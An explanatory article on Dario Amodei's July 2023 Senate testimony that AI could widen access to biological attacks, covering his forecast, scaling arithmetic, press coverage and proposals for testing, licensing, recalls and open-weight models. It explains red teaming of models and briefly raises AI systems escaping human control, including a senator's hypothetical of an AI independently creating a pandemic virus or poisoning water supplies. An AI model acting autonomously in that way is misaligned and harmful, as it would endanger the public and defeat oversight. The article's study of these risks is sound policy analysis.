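# Dario Amodei's Senate testimony on AI and biological weapons

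## When did the hearing take place, and what was it about?

On 25 July 2023, a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how Congress should regulate AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was one of three witnesses. He said that AI systems might, within two to three years, enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He said that existing systems could supply some of the expert knowledge involved, but only patchily, and that he was worried about how they would develop without safeguards.

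The subcommittee met on Tuesday 25 July 2023, from 3:07 to 5:22 in the afternoon, in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024; S. Hrg. 118-108). The hearing's full title was "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". The committee's web page for the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists the same day, room and witnesses, and Amodei's *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) has the same date at the top.

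Some accounts place the testimony in February 2026. The most likely cause is an old news story that websites keep showing under new dates. Diane Bartz's Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, appears on the Indian site ThePrint below a banner reading "Wednesday, December 10, 2025". The Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News has an undated copy, and one saved version opens with prayer times for the third day of Ramadan, which fell in late February in 2026. But the story mentions White House pledges made "last week", which fits only July 2023, and identifies Richard Blumenthal as the subcommittee's chair, a post that Marsha Blackburn holds in the 2025–26 Congress. The subcommittee did meet on 10 February 2026, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Arctic Frost Accountability* (2026) lists as witnesses only lawyers for AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon,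 a former prosecutor and another lawyer. Amodei's reported Senate appointments that day were a closed-door meeting with Republicans on the Banking Committee, according to Rabello (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*, and a private one-on-one with Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei to Meet With Sen. Warren on Tuesday*.

The error matters because the testimony was a forecast. Two to three years from July 2023 runs out between the summers of 2025 and 2026, so there is by now something to compare it with. Move the hearing to February 2026 and the same words become a prediction about 2028 or 2029. (Amodei did appeal to Congress about biological weapons in 2026, but in writing and in June. Fortune (2026) reported that he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI had signed an open letter asking the government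 to screen purchases of synthetic materials that could go into such weapons.)

### The subcommittee and its witnesses

Patrick Leahy, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, set up its Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law in February 2011. EPIC's *Chairman Leahy Announces New Subcommittee on Privacy and Technology* (2011) described the subcommittee's field as privacy law, business practices, social networking sites and the privacy side of emerging technologies. The subcommittee took up biological weapons, a subject far from that field, because its two leaders in 2023, the Democrat Blumenthal of Connecticut and the Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, were using it to work towards a law on AI in general.

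They had already held one prominent hearing on the subject on 16 May 2023, when the subcommittee heard from Altman, whose company makes the chatbot ChatGPT, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush version of what they said. Blumenthal opened that session with a computer-made imitation of his voice reading words ChatGPT had written. The July hearing was meant to move from general principles to specific recommendations that senators could put into a bill.

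Witnesses at a hearing of this kind take an oath, read short statements, submit longer ones in writing and then answer questions, but the hearing itself decides nothing. At this one, five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, and each senator had seven minutes per round of questions. The hearing lasted two and a quarter hours, and biology was a fairly small part of it. Senators also asked about faked election material, phone scams with cloned voices, songwriters' income, the concentration of chip manufacturing in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan contractors who had screened violent text for OpenAI.

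Amodei testified alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio founded the Mila research institute and did some of the early work on deep learning, the method of training layered artificial neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Amodei mentioned in his written testimony that all three had signed a public statement that year on AI as a possible threat to humanity, so the panel had no one to argue that the danger was overblown. It also had no biosecurity specialist, so on that subject the senators heard a company executive summarise work that his staff had done with outside experts.

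Anthropic was a young company, and many people in the room probably knew it mainly as a rival to OpenAI, where Amodei used to work. It is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Earlier that month it had released Claude 2, its competitor to ChatGPT, to users in the United States. Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic and held a stake of at least 10 per cent. Amodei said this sounded "broadly correct" and added that Google controlled no seats on the board.

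### What companies had already promised

The senators met eight months after ChatGPT's public release, and the government had just taken its first major step in response. On Friday 21 July, four days before the hearing, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

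In the first of eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test their models before major public releases, partly with independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to chemical, biological and radiological risks, including how a system could make it easier to develop or acquire a weapon. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do, study harms such as bias, and use AI to address problems like cancer and climate change.

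Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. The promises therefore excluded every model the public could use in July 2023, and nobody had to go back and test a model already on sale. That limit is defensible if the danger lies with the next generation of models, as Amodei believed.

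The commitments also had no enforcement mechanism. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. They quoted James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who doubted from past experience that technology companies would honour a voluntary pledge. In its own text, the administration called the commitments a first step, to remain in effect until regulations on the same issues came into force. At the hearing, Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". OpenAI, one of the original seven signatories, has since taken a similar view, at least of the systems now in prospect, and asks in a later policy statement for mandatory national safety requirements.

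### The terms of the argument

Amodei's warning was about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and carry out tasks in words. In training, a program repeatedly predicts what comes next in a passage and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to predict slightly better next time. Altman's written testimony in May, quoted in *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* on the site beSpacific, compared the result to a phone's auto-complete function, on a far larger and more complex scale. The comparison is fair, but it understates what LLMs can do. For example, an LLM given a recipe for four people can write a usable shopping list for ten, minus the nuts, although no programmer wrote a rule for that request. This generality also makes the technology hard to restrict, because its makers did not build its abilities in cooking or biology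 as separate functions.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were frontier models in July 2023, but neither would be close to the frontier today. Findings about "frontier models" therefore go out of date, and a reassuring result from 2023 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Companies usually keep their best models on their own computers and let customers send in questions. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained numbers (the "weights"), so anyone can download the model and run it unsupervised. A small manufacturer might use one to translate its instruction manuals on an office computer with no internet connection, which is cheap and keeps its documents private. Amodei told the senators that a company running its own model can monitor use, change what the model will do and cut off a user who abuses it, but loses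 these options once it releases the weights. He and the others mostly said "open source", the usual phrase in 2023, although Amodei thought it a bit of a misnomer for very large models from very large companies.

Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour from it. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor that is supposed to give pupils hints but never the finished answer, and a few teachers spend a week before term trying to get finished answers out of it. If they succeed, the school knows the tutor has a flaw, and the maker can work on a repair. If they fail, the school learns less, because the tutor may be sound or the teachers may have been less inventive than the pupils will be. Tests for dangerous knowledge have the same limitation, and much depends on who does the testing and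 how long they have. A model that refuses to answer may still have the information, so a test of its refusals measures its safeguards, which stop it from giving dangerous help, more than it measures what the model knows.

In his statement, Amodei spoke of "knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", which covers at least two different things. Part of it could be information that an expert could write down but that nobody has published in one convenient place. Part of it could be tacit knowledge, a term Amodei did not use, which means practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. For example, a bread recipe may tell the reader to knead until the dough feels elastic, but this is not much use to someone who has never made bread. An LLM trained on an enormous amount of text might plausibly help with the first kind of knowledge. It is much less obvious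 whether it can talk a beginner through the second, and much of the later disagreement about his warning is about this question.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. Suppose two hundred people who have never baked each try to make a decent sourdough loaf, half using the internet and half using the internet and an LLM. If 40 of the first hundred succeed and 50 of the second, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a quarter more successes. A model that recites a flawless recipe provides no uplift if the first group found the same recipe by searching. When success is rare, the relative increase can be large even though the absolute increase is small. Going from one successful loaf in a hundred to two doubles the success rate, but the one extra loaf could easily be luck.

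The choice of participants matters as much as the arithmetic. A beginner might gain a lot from the model while a professional baker gains nothing, or the reverse, if only the professional knows which questions to ask. Researchers who study this question in biology call people with little or no laboratory training novices, and Amodei's claim was largely about them. Specialists with the relevant expertise already existed, but he said the scarcity of that expertise was part of what "currently keeps us safe from attacks", and he feared that an AI system would make it much less scarce.

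## What exactly did Amodei tell the senators?

Amodei made his argument to the subcommittee in six pages of written testimony, repeated it in a few minutes of speech, and returned to it several times when senators asked questions. When he spoke, he left out the condition he had attached to his forecast and his warning that the rules he wanted might slow AI development, but he added that scarce expertise helps to keep the public safe.

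In his written testimony, Amodei briefly defended building AI at all, then grouped its risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks were already present or about to be, such as loss of privacy, copyright disputes, biased or false output, and propaganda. The medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for someone to use them for large-scale destruction, above all through biology. The long-term risks came from systems that act on the world with little supervision, and extended to a threat to humanity as a whole. He acknowledged that AI's effect on jobs did not fit neatly into any of these periods.

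Amodei wanted the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. Short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress already had proposals for dealing with them. Long-term risks were too abstract to make policy about directly, and he thought work on nearer dangers would be good practice for handling them. He reported research only on biology, but suspected that similar misuse might be possible in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology.

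### What he asserted and what he forecast

Amodei's argument about biology starts from the fact that some steps in producing biological weapons require expert knowledge that few people have, which protects the public by accident. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he called this "one of the things" keeping the public safe, and he did not list the others. They presumably include the difficulty of getting materials and equipment, and how few people want to make such weapons. An AI system that made the expertise widely available would therefore remove one barrier among several.

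Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply the missing knowledge. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes the project. The researchers found that the tools of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei called this the first sign of danger. He said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected two to three years later suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in "all the missing pieces", so that many more people could carry out large-scale biological attacks.

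Amodei said that in 2023 scarce knowledge was a barrier and that existing AI had begun to get around it in places. What he said about AI supplying all of the missing knowledge was a forecast. He did not quantify the "substantial risk" or how many more people would be capable of an attack, and he did not predict that an attack would happen. The written version is more careful on this last point because it refers to people with the "technical capability" to mount an attack, which they might never use.

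The senators could not check the claims themselves. Amodei understandably described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", because a fuller account might help people seeking such weapons, and he offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He added that government officials who had already heard the results all found them disturbing. Their reaction is some evidence that the results were serious, but it does not show what the study measured.

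Amodei also wrote that the risk would be substantial "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", a condition he left out when he spoke. Anthropic had already trained its model to be less likely to answer potentially harmful requests, and had built systems to identify and stop users who broke its rules. Amodei worried that other developers might not do the same, or that someone might build a model from scratch, steal one, or adapt an open-weight model once such models became powerful enough.

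The condition makes the forecast harder to test. A model might have the ability Amodei predicted while its safeguards kept most users from accessing it, so the absence of an attack by 2026 would not by itself prove him wrong.

### The years he named

Amodei gave the same period, two to three years, throughout the afternoon, but with varying confidence. In his prepared statement, he said there was a "substantial risk" within that time. Later, he made a stronger claim when he told Blumenthal that the biological risks "are likely to come in 2 to 3 years". When the discussion turned to open-weight models, he applied the period specifically to frontier models.

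Amodei named calendar years only near the end of the hearing, after Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. He asked for testing and said it had to happen fast. To focus people's minds on the biological risks, he said, he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He said that if nothing was restraining AI systems by then, "we're going to have a really bad time".

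These years are both a forecast and a deadline for Congress. The first two match the period he had been giving all afternoon. The third was much earlier, less than eighteen months away, and he gave it only "some chance".

Bengio was less sure about timing, though he was discussing a different milestone, AI systems more capable than people. He told the senators that these could take a few years or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict". Amodei had written that progress in AI is predictable and driven by a few simple factors. He had some grounds for this, and his written testimony gives the numbers.

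### How fast the inputs were growing

Amodei wrote that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, and chip speed was doubling every one to two years. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year, so a developer needed about half as much computing as a year earlier to get the same result.

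He called the combined growth "staggering" but did not calculate it. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of two) each year, so the slowest combination is 2 × 1.41 × 2, or about 5.7 times a year. The fastest is 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times a year. This growth compounds, so squaring the yearly figure gives the growth over two years, and cubing it gives the growth over three.

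| | Slowest case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2 | 5 |
| Speed of chips, per year | 1.41 | 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | 2 | 2 |
| Combined, per year | about 5.7 | 20 |
| Combined, over two years | 32 | 400 |
| Combined, over three years | about 181 | 8,000 |

Over the forecast period, the inputs to the best models would therefore grow between 32 and 8,000 times. The top of that range is 250 times the bottom, which is wide for a forecast described as a straightforward extrapolation. But even the lowest figure is large, and it supports his advice that Congress should write rules for the technology that will exist in two or three years.

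Later measurements suggest that Amodei underestimated the growth, if anything. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020. That is within the range of 2.8 to 10 times a year implied by Amodei's figures for the number and speed of chips. But he assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability each year, while Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that it falls about sixfold. Multiplying the two estimates gives growth of 30 times a year, or 27,000 times over three years, which is well above his fastest case. This calculation is crude because the estimates come from different data and cover different periods.

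### Why this does not give a date

Even if Amodei had known the growth figure exactly, he could not have calculated from it when an AI system would gain a particular ability.

The amount of computing used to train a model does predict its loss very well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It falls along a power law, so multiplying the computing by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. The exponent in that law is small. If it were 0.05, for example, 32 times the computing would cut the loss by about 16 per cent, and 8,000 times would cut it by about 36 per cent. The second model would not be 8,000 times as clever, and no one could tell from its lower loss alone whether it could translate a contract or plan an experiment.

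The year before the hearing, Amodei and colleagues published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), which argued that a model's general performance improves smoothly with scale while specific abilities can appear suddenly. The paper compared this to forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

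One of the paper's examples was how well versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, added three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were right less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions might have concluded that such models could not add. The paper warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

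A weak result in 2023 could turn into a strong one within a single generation of models, which is a good reason to worry early. But the jump might come after one year or after six, so there is also reason to doubt any particular date. Amodei gave the senators a trend for the inputs but only one data point, from 2023, for what AI could do in biology, and he didn't show them how that ability changed as the inputs grew.

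Later research has not closed this gap. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to a test's setup could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more encouraging, drawing on earlier work to argue that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. That helps in comparing two models, but their abilities may still be hard to predict.

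Developers now also rely on methods that the 2023 formula did not clearly cover. One is a second stage of training, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage, which trains it on text, but does not reflect the second. Another method is to let a finished model do more computing before it answers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, attributes some of the past year's improvement to this method. It also describes the leading systems as "jagged", meaning they can do some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones.

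Jaggedness matters here because Amodei's forecast was about all the missing pieces. A system that supplied nine out of ten would be alarming, but it would not fulfil the forecast if the tenth was still a barrier. If some of the pieces are tacit knowledge, extra computing might not provide them, however much is added. His extrapolation is best read as the informed judgement of someone who had watched these models improve for years. The arithmetic makes it plausible that AI would be far more capable by 2025 or 2026, but it cannot show that AI would have this particular ability.

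### How the press reported it

Many people will know the testimony only from the Reuters report, which later circulated under the wrong dates. Its wording changes Amodei's claim. Reuters wrote that AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors" develop biological weapons, but "unskilled" was the reporter's word. Amodei spoke of "many more actors", which could include a trained scientist from another field as well as someone with no laboratory experience. "Unskilled" is a fair guess at part of what he meant, but he never said how little skill would be enough. Bengio came closer to doing so when he told the senators that, as openly released systems improve, bad actors will not need "very strong expertise".

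Reuters also cut the main finding short. It quoted Amodei as saying that today's AI tools can fill in some of the steps, and put a full stop where he had continued that they did so "incompletely and unreliably". It then joined the end of his forecast to the next sentence, so the quotation about a "grave threat" no longer refers to systems two to three years away, a period the story never mentions. Reuters did report that he considered this a "medium-term" risk. But it also reported him as saying that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon, which seems inconsistent with the quotation about filling in some of the steps.

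Other outlets reported the passage with varying accuracy. Fox News quoted it almost in full, with both the qualification and the time frame. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indianapolis business paper IBJ, said the danger could come "in as little as two years", the short end of his range. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) said he warned that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence. In the transcript, Bengio is the one who talks about revising such estimates.

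### What he asked Congress to do

Amodei made three requests, which he meant to support one another. Securing the AI supply chain would preserve the American lead, giving the country "breathing room" to impose strict safety tests on its own companies. (Bloomberg printed the phrase as "growing room", which obscures his point.) Funding the science of measurement would make those tests useful.

Amodei used "supply chain" to mean everything from the machines that make chips, through the chips themselves, to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted developers of frontier models to have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. On the day of the hearing, his company, Anthropic, published *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which explains what this might involve. Under its main proposal, no employee would have permanent access to the most sensitive systems. Anyone who needed access would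 ask a colleague for it, give a reason, and get it for a limited time. The government could require such practices from the AI and cloud companies it buys from. Anthropic was still introducing them itself.

Companies could start protecting models in this way at once, but chip manufacturing would take much longer to change. Amodei told Hawley that moving production to the United States looked likely to take five to seven years, while the "very scary applications" were two to three years away. He used this gap to argue for moving faster. By his own estimates, new American factories would come too late to affect the biological risk he was describing.

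Amodei's central request was for compulsory testing. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if they are badly designed or misused. He said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outside parties and by national security experts in government. In writing, he added that developers should also test at regular points during training to catch dangerous abilities before they developed further. The tests would first address biological and other national security risks, but the same system could also cover bias, privacy and a model's ability to escape human control. Companies had just promised the White House some testing of this kind, but Amodei wanted a law that required both the tests and a passing result.

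Amodei acknowledged that the tests would probably pass an unsafe model at least once, so he agreed with Blumenthal and Russell that there should also be a way to recall or modify a model after release. He thought the law should leave room to change the tests as people learned more. He did not much mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran them, as long as it happened quickly.

Amodei asked for research money because of the same weaknesses. He said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, and wide release "is what creates the risk". He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested that Congress fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, and a proposed National AI Research Resource that would let more researchers study the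 problem.

In his written testimony, Amodei also said there was "a real possibility" that strict standards would substantially slow AI development, because AI systems were so hard to control, even for developers who made safety a priority. He wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome", but hoped that companies would instead race to be the first to deploy such systems safely. He did not mention a slowdown in his spoken statement, and said only that balancing the risks of AI against its benefits would be difficult.

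## How did senators of both parties respond?

Senators of both parties said that AI needed federal rules, but only Blumenthal spoke about biological danger. Reuters combined the two points in its headline, "bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack". The article quotes one senator from each party, and neither quotation mentions biology. Hawley calls for safeguards in general terms, and Blumenthal refers to experts warning of human extinction. Blumenthal's sentence about extinction is not in the official transcript, although he made a similar point at greater length. Later that week, Reuters' *Alarmed by AI's potential, US Senate to summon experts* (2023) repeated the claim that Democrats and Republicans had voiced alarm about biological weapons.

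Three of the subcommittee's six Democrats and two of its five Republicans attended. Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) and Marsha Blackburn (a Tennessee Republican) asked all the questions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript lists Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, as present but has no words from him.

Concern about AI and biological weapons crossed party lines in the wider Senate, though not at this hearing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* describes two Democrats and two Republicans who met almost weekly in 2023 to work out rules against AI's worst threats, and it lists biological weapons first among those threats. Senator Budd's office's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats* announces legislation on the same danger from a Republican and a Democrat, neither of them on this subcommittee.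 *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Klobuchar was drafting an AI safety bill with two Republicans, one of whom said it would address biological and nuclear threats.

### Blumenthal on pandemics

Blumenthal opened by saying that people in Connecticut kept describing AI to him as "scary". They focused on the idea of a machine out of control, perhaps creating "pandemic-grade viruses". He said that several witnesses expected the worst biological dangers within two years, and that it might take less. Amodei had written that these dangers were two to three years away.

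In his second round of questions, Blumenthal described a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own", decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply. Amodei's testimony was about the danger from people who want to carry out an attack, whom a company can refuse to help. Blumenthal's example involves no such person, and the difficulty is keeping control of the AI itself. Amodei separated the two dangers in his reply, and expected the risks from truly autonomous systems to come later than the biological ones, though perhaps not much later.

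Senator Blumenthal's office left this distinction out of its summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The summary quotes the senator's line about the pandemic virus, but includes only the part of Amodei's reply about autonomous models. It omits Amodei's forecast that many more people might become able to carry out biological attacks.

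Blumenthal wanted a new agency that would license companies doing high-risk work, enforce rules and pay for research into countermeasures. He compared this research to the work that gave cars seat belts and air bags. The witnesses nodded when he said people should also be able to sue AI companies directly, because industries often capture the agencies meant to regulate them.

### What the other senators asked

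Hawley was mainly interested in who controls AI. He established the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, then asked why the companies had not publicised the investment when it happened. Amodei said he could not speak for Google, and that the relationship was mostly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at present. Hawley pointed out that he had asked about plans, and Amodei said he couldn't speak to future possibilities. The Information, a technology news site, headlined its story "Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship".

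Hawley argued that a company's good intentions offer little protection. Amodei had said Anthropic trained Claude on written principles, including one against misinformation. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who owns the technology, and that Google or Microsoft might see nothing wrong with using it to hold people's attention for as long as possible.

Hawley's four stated priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security. On national security, he took up Amodei's testimony about chips rather than biological weapons. He asked what would happen to AI production if China invaded Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes a large share of the most important chips. Russell said the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble", and that as far as he knew there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories in an invasion. Hawley called that the best case, and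 argued for separating American supply chains from China.

He also entered into the record a Wall Street Journal article about the Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI. They earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average. OpenAI said it had thought they were getting more than $12. Amodei replied that Anthropic used one copy of its AI system to help train another, which reduced the need for such work. He believed that more than 75 per cent of its contractors' workers were in the United States and Canada, all paid above California's minimum wage.

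Hawley's question about urgent steps led Amodei to name calendar years for the biological risks, but Hawley did not follow up. He thanked the witnesses and asked whether AI companies should pay people for the use of their personal data. His office's account of the hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the role of big technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving overseas, but does not mention biology.

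Klobuchar chaired the committee that handles election law, and she was worried about faked videos of candidates. She thought a small label at the end of a video would not be enough. Russell suggested a big red frame around any machine-made image. She also asked about criminals who copy a granddaughter's voice and telephone her grandmother for money, which small banks had raised with her. Amodei said this was already illegal and that he would support stronger protections. When she asked about a federal law to protect people's names, images and voices, Bengio said that counterfeiting a human being should carry penalties at least as high as counterfeiting money. (Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's summary of the hearing, gives this remark to Amodei.)

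Blackburn asked about privacy and about musicians in Nashville. She cited the country singer Martina McBride, who had to refresh Spotify's suggestions for a country playlist 13 times before a song by a woman came up. Blackburn also asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no.

As Crowell & Moring noted, all four of these senators brought up the harm done by social media, and they did not want Congress to be as slow to act again. This shared regret helps explain why they could agree on remedies while having different dangers in mind. For example, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), which Senator Hawley's office published seven weeks before the hearing, proposes licences for companies that work on generative AI. Hawley wanted them for the sake of consumers and transparency, but a licensing system could also cover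 biological risks. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said there was "bipartisan unanimity" on the need for guidance from the federal government.

### Licences, recalls and liability

Bengio and Russell had more to say than most of the senators about how the law might prevent biological misuse. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) lists four things that determine how much harm an AI system can do: who has access to it, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. Access matters most for biological misuse. Bengio pointed out that very few people may fly passenger jets, and the authorities select them for skill and trustworthiness. He wanted similar licences for people and companies with access to highly capable AI, and a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Only licence holders could obtain the most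 advanced trained models.

He saw that this could leave a few corporations with a great deal of power, so he wanted a substantial share of the licensed organisations to be required to serve public goals. He also proposed controls outside the AI industry, including limits on how biotechnology companies share sensitive data. These controls would still help if an AI developer ignored the rules.

Bengio told the senators that good regulation might reduce the chance of a "rogue AI" by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain how he reached that figure, which refers to systems that escape human control and has little bearing on biological attacks. He added that rules would be less effective against people who ignore them, so he wanted non-profit laboratories, run jointly with allied countries, where specialists in AI, national security and biological weapons would work together on defences.

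Russell (2023) wrote in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that systems which give guidance on developing biological or chemical weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". He thought AI companies should have to prove that their products meet safety criteria before selling them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. Under his proposal, if a system broke the rules, the government would order it off the market until the company could show that the system would never break them again. A company could go bankrupt waiting, which would give it a strong reason to understand its systems beforehand.

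Read literally, this rule might have forced the recall of every leading chatbot. Russell wrote that training had made ChatGPT less likely to help with biological weapons but had not eliminated such answers. He seems to have accepted the consequence, since he told the senators that developers might call the standard too hard to meet, and that "this is no excuse". A less drastic law would have to define how serious or how frequent a failure must be before a recall.

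Blumenthal liked the idea of recalls, but he had been a state attorney general, as had Hawley, and remembered that many consumers did nothing when a manufacturer recalled a product. He also noted that an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to tell anyone, whereas aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents. All three witnesses supported a similar requirement for AI. Amodei said that many AI policy questions involve important trade-offs, but he did not think this was one of them.

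### The exchange on open-weight models

A recall works only if the company still controls the product. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked about open-weight models, giving the example of Meta's LLaMA. Meta had released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the full model was on a file-sharing network. In June, Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. Their letter, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), lists spam, fraud, malware, harassment and violations of privacy, but not biology. It also fairly describes the case for openness, which is that outside researchers can find and fix flaws, and that a handful of companies are less likely to dominate the field.

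Bengio had supported open source throughout his career and thought only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous. But he pointed out that while training a large model might cost $100 million, adapting a released one to a new purpose was very cheap. Earlier in the hearing, he had suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more of these large models. He thought this was practical because so few companies could make them. He also wanted the government to define a dangerous system and update the definition over time, since the companies that had just made promises to the White House probably each had their own.

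Amodei was less worried than Bengio about the models already available. He said that the benefits of small and medium-sized models might outweigh the drawbacks, and that even the largest released so far carried "relatively limited" risks. Considering only those models, he was not sure he had any objection. He worried that developers would keep releasing larger models until one had the biological abilities he expected of frontier models, and that its developer could not monitor or withdraw it after release. He allowed that there might be ways to release a model with safeguards that are harder to get around, but he called this a much harder problem and said that Congress should challenge the advocates of open release to solve it.

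Russell thought the law should make developers share responsibility for what happens after release. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, he said, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company. Liability might deter a large company like Meta, but it would do little about copies already in circulation. In his written testimony, Russell described policing the spread of software as "essentially impossible" and suggested controlling the hardware instead. Only a few manufacturers can make advanced chips, so governments might require computers to reject any program that lacks proof of its safety. He admitted this would be a huge undertaking.

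Nobody on the panel spoke for Meta or defended releasing the most capable models. Hawley had finished his questions by then and took no part, although the subject bears directly on his main complaint, because restricting downloads would leave the strongest AI in the hands of the few companies he distrusted. He had acknowledged this problem in the letter he signed in June, but neither he nor Blumenthal asked the witnesses about it.

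### Who should test for biological danger?

Blumenthal also asked who was qualified to test a model for biological risks. He recalled that Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts for many months, while another company, which he did not name, had "basically used graduate students". He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers.

An expert testing a model is more likely than a student to notice when an answer sounds right but is wrong, and to know which answers would matter. A student may better represent the less experienced people whom AI might help, but could easily misjudge the model's answers.

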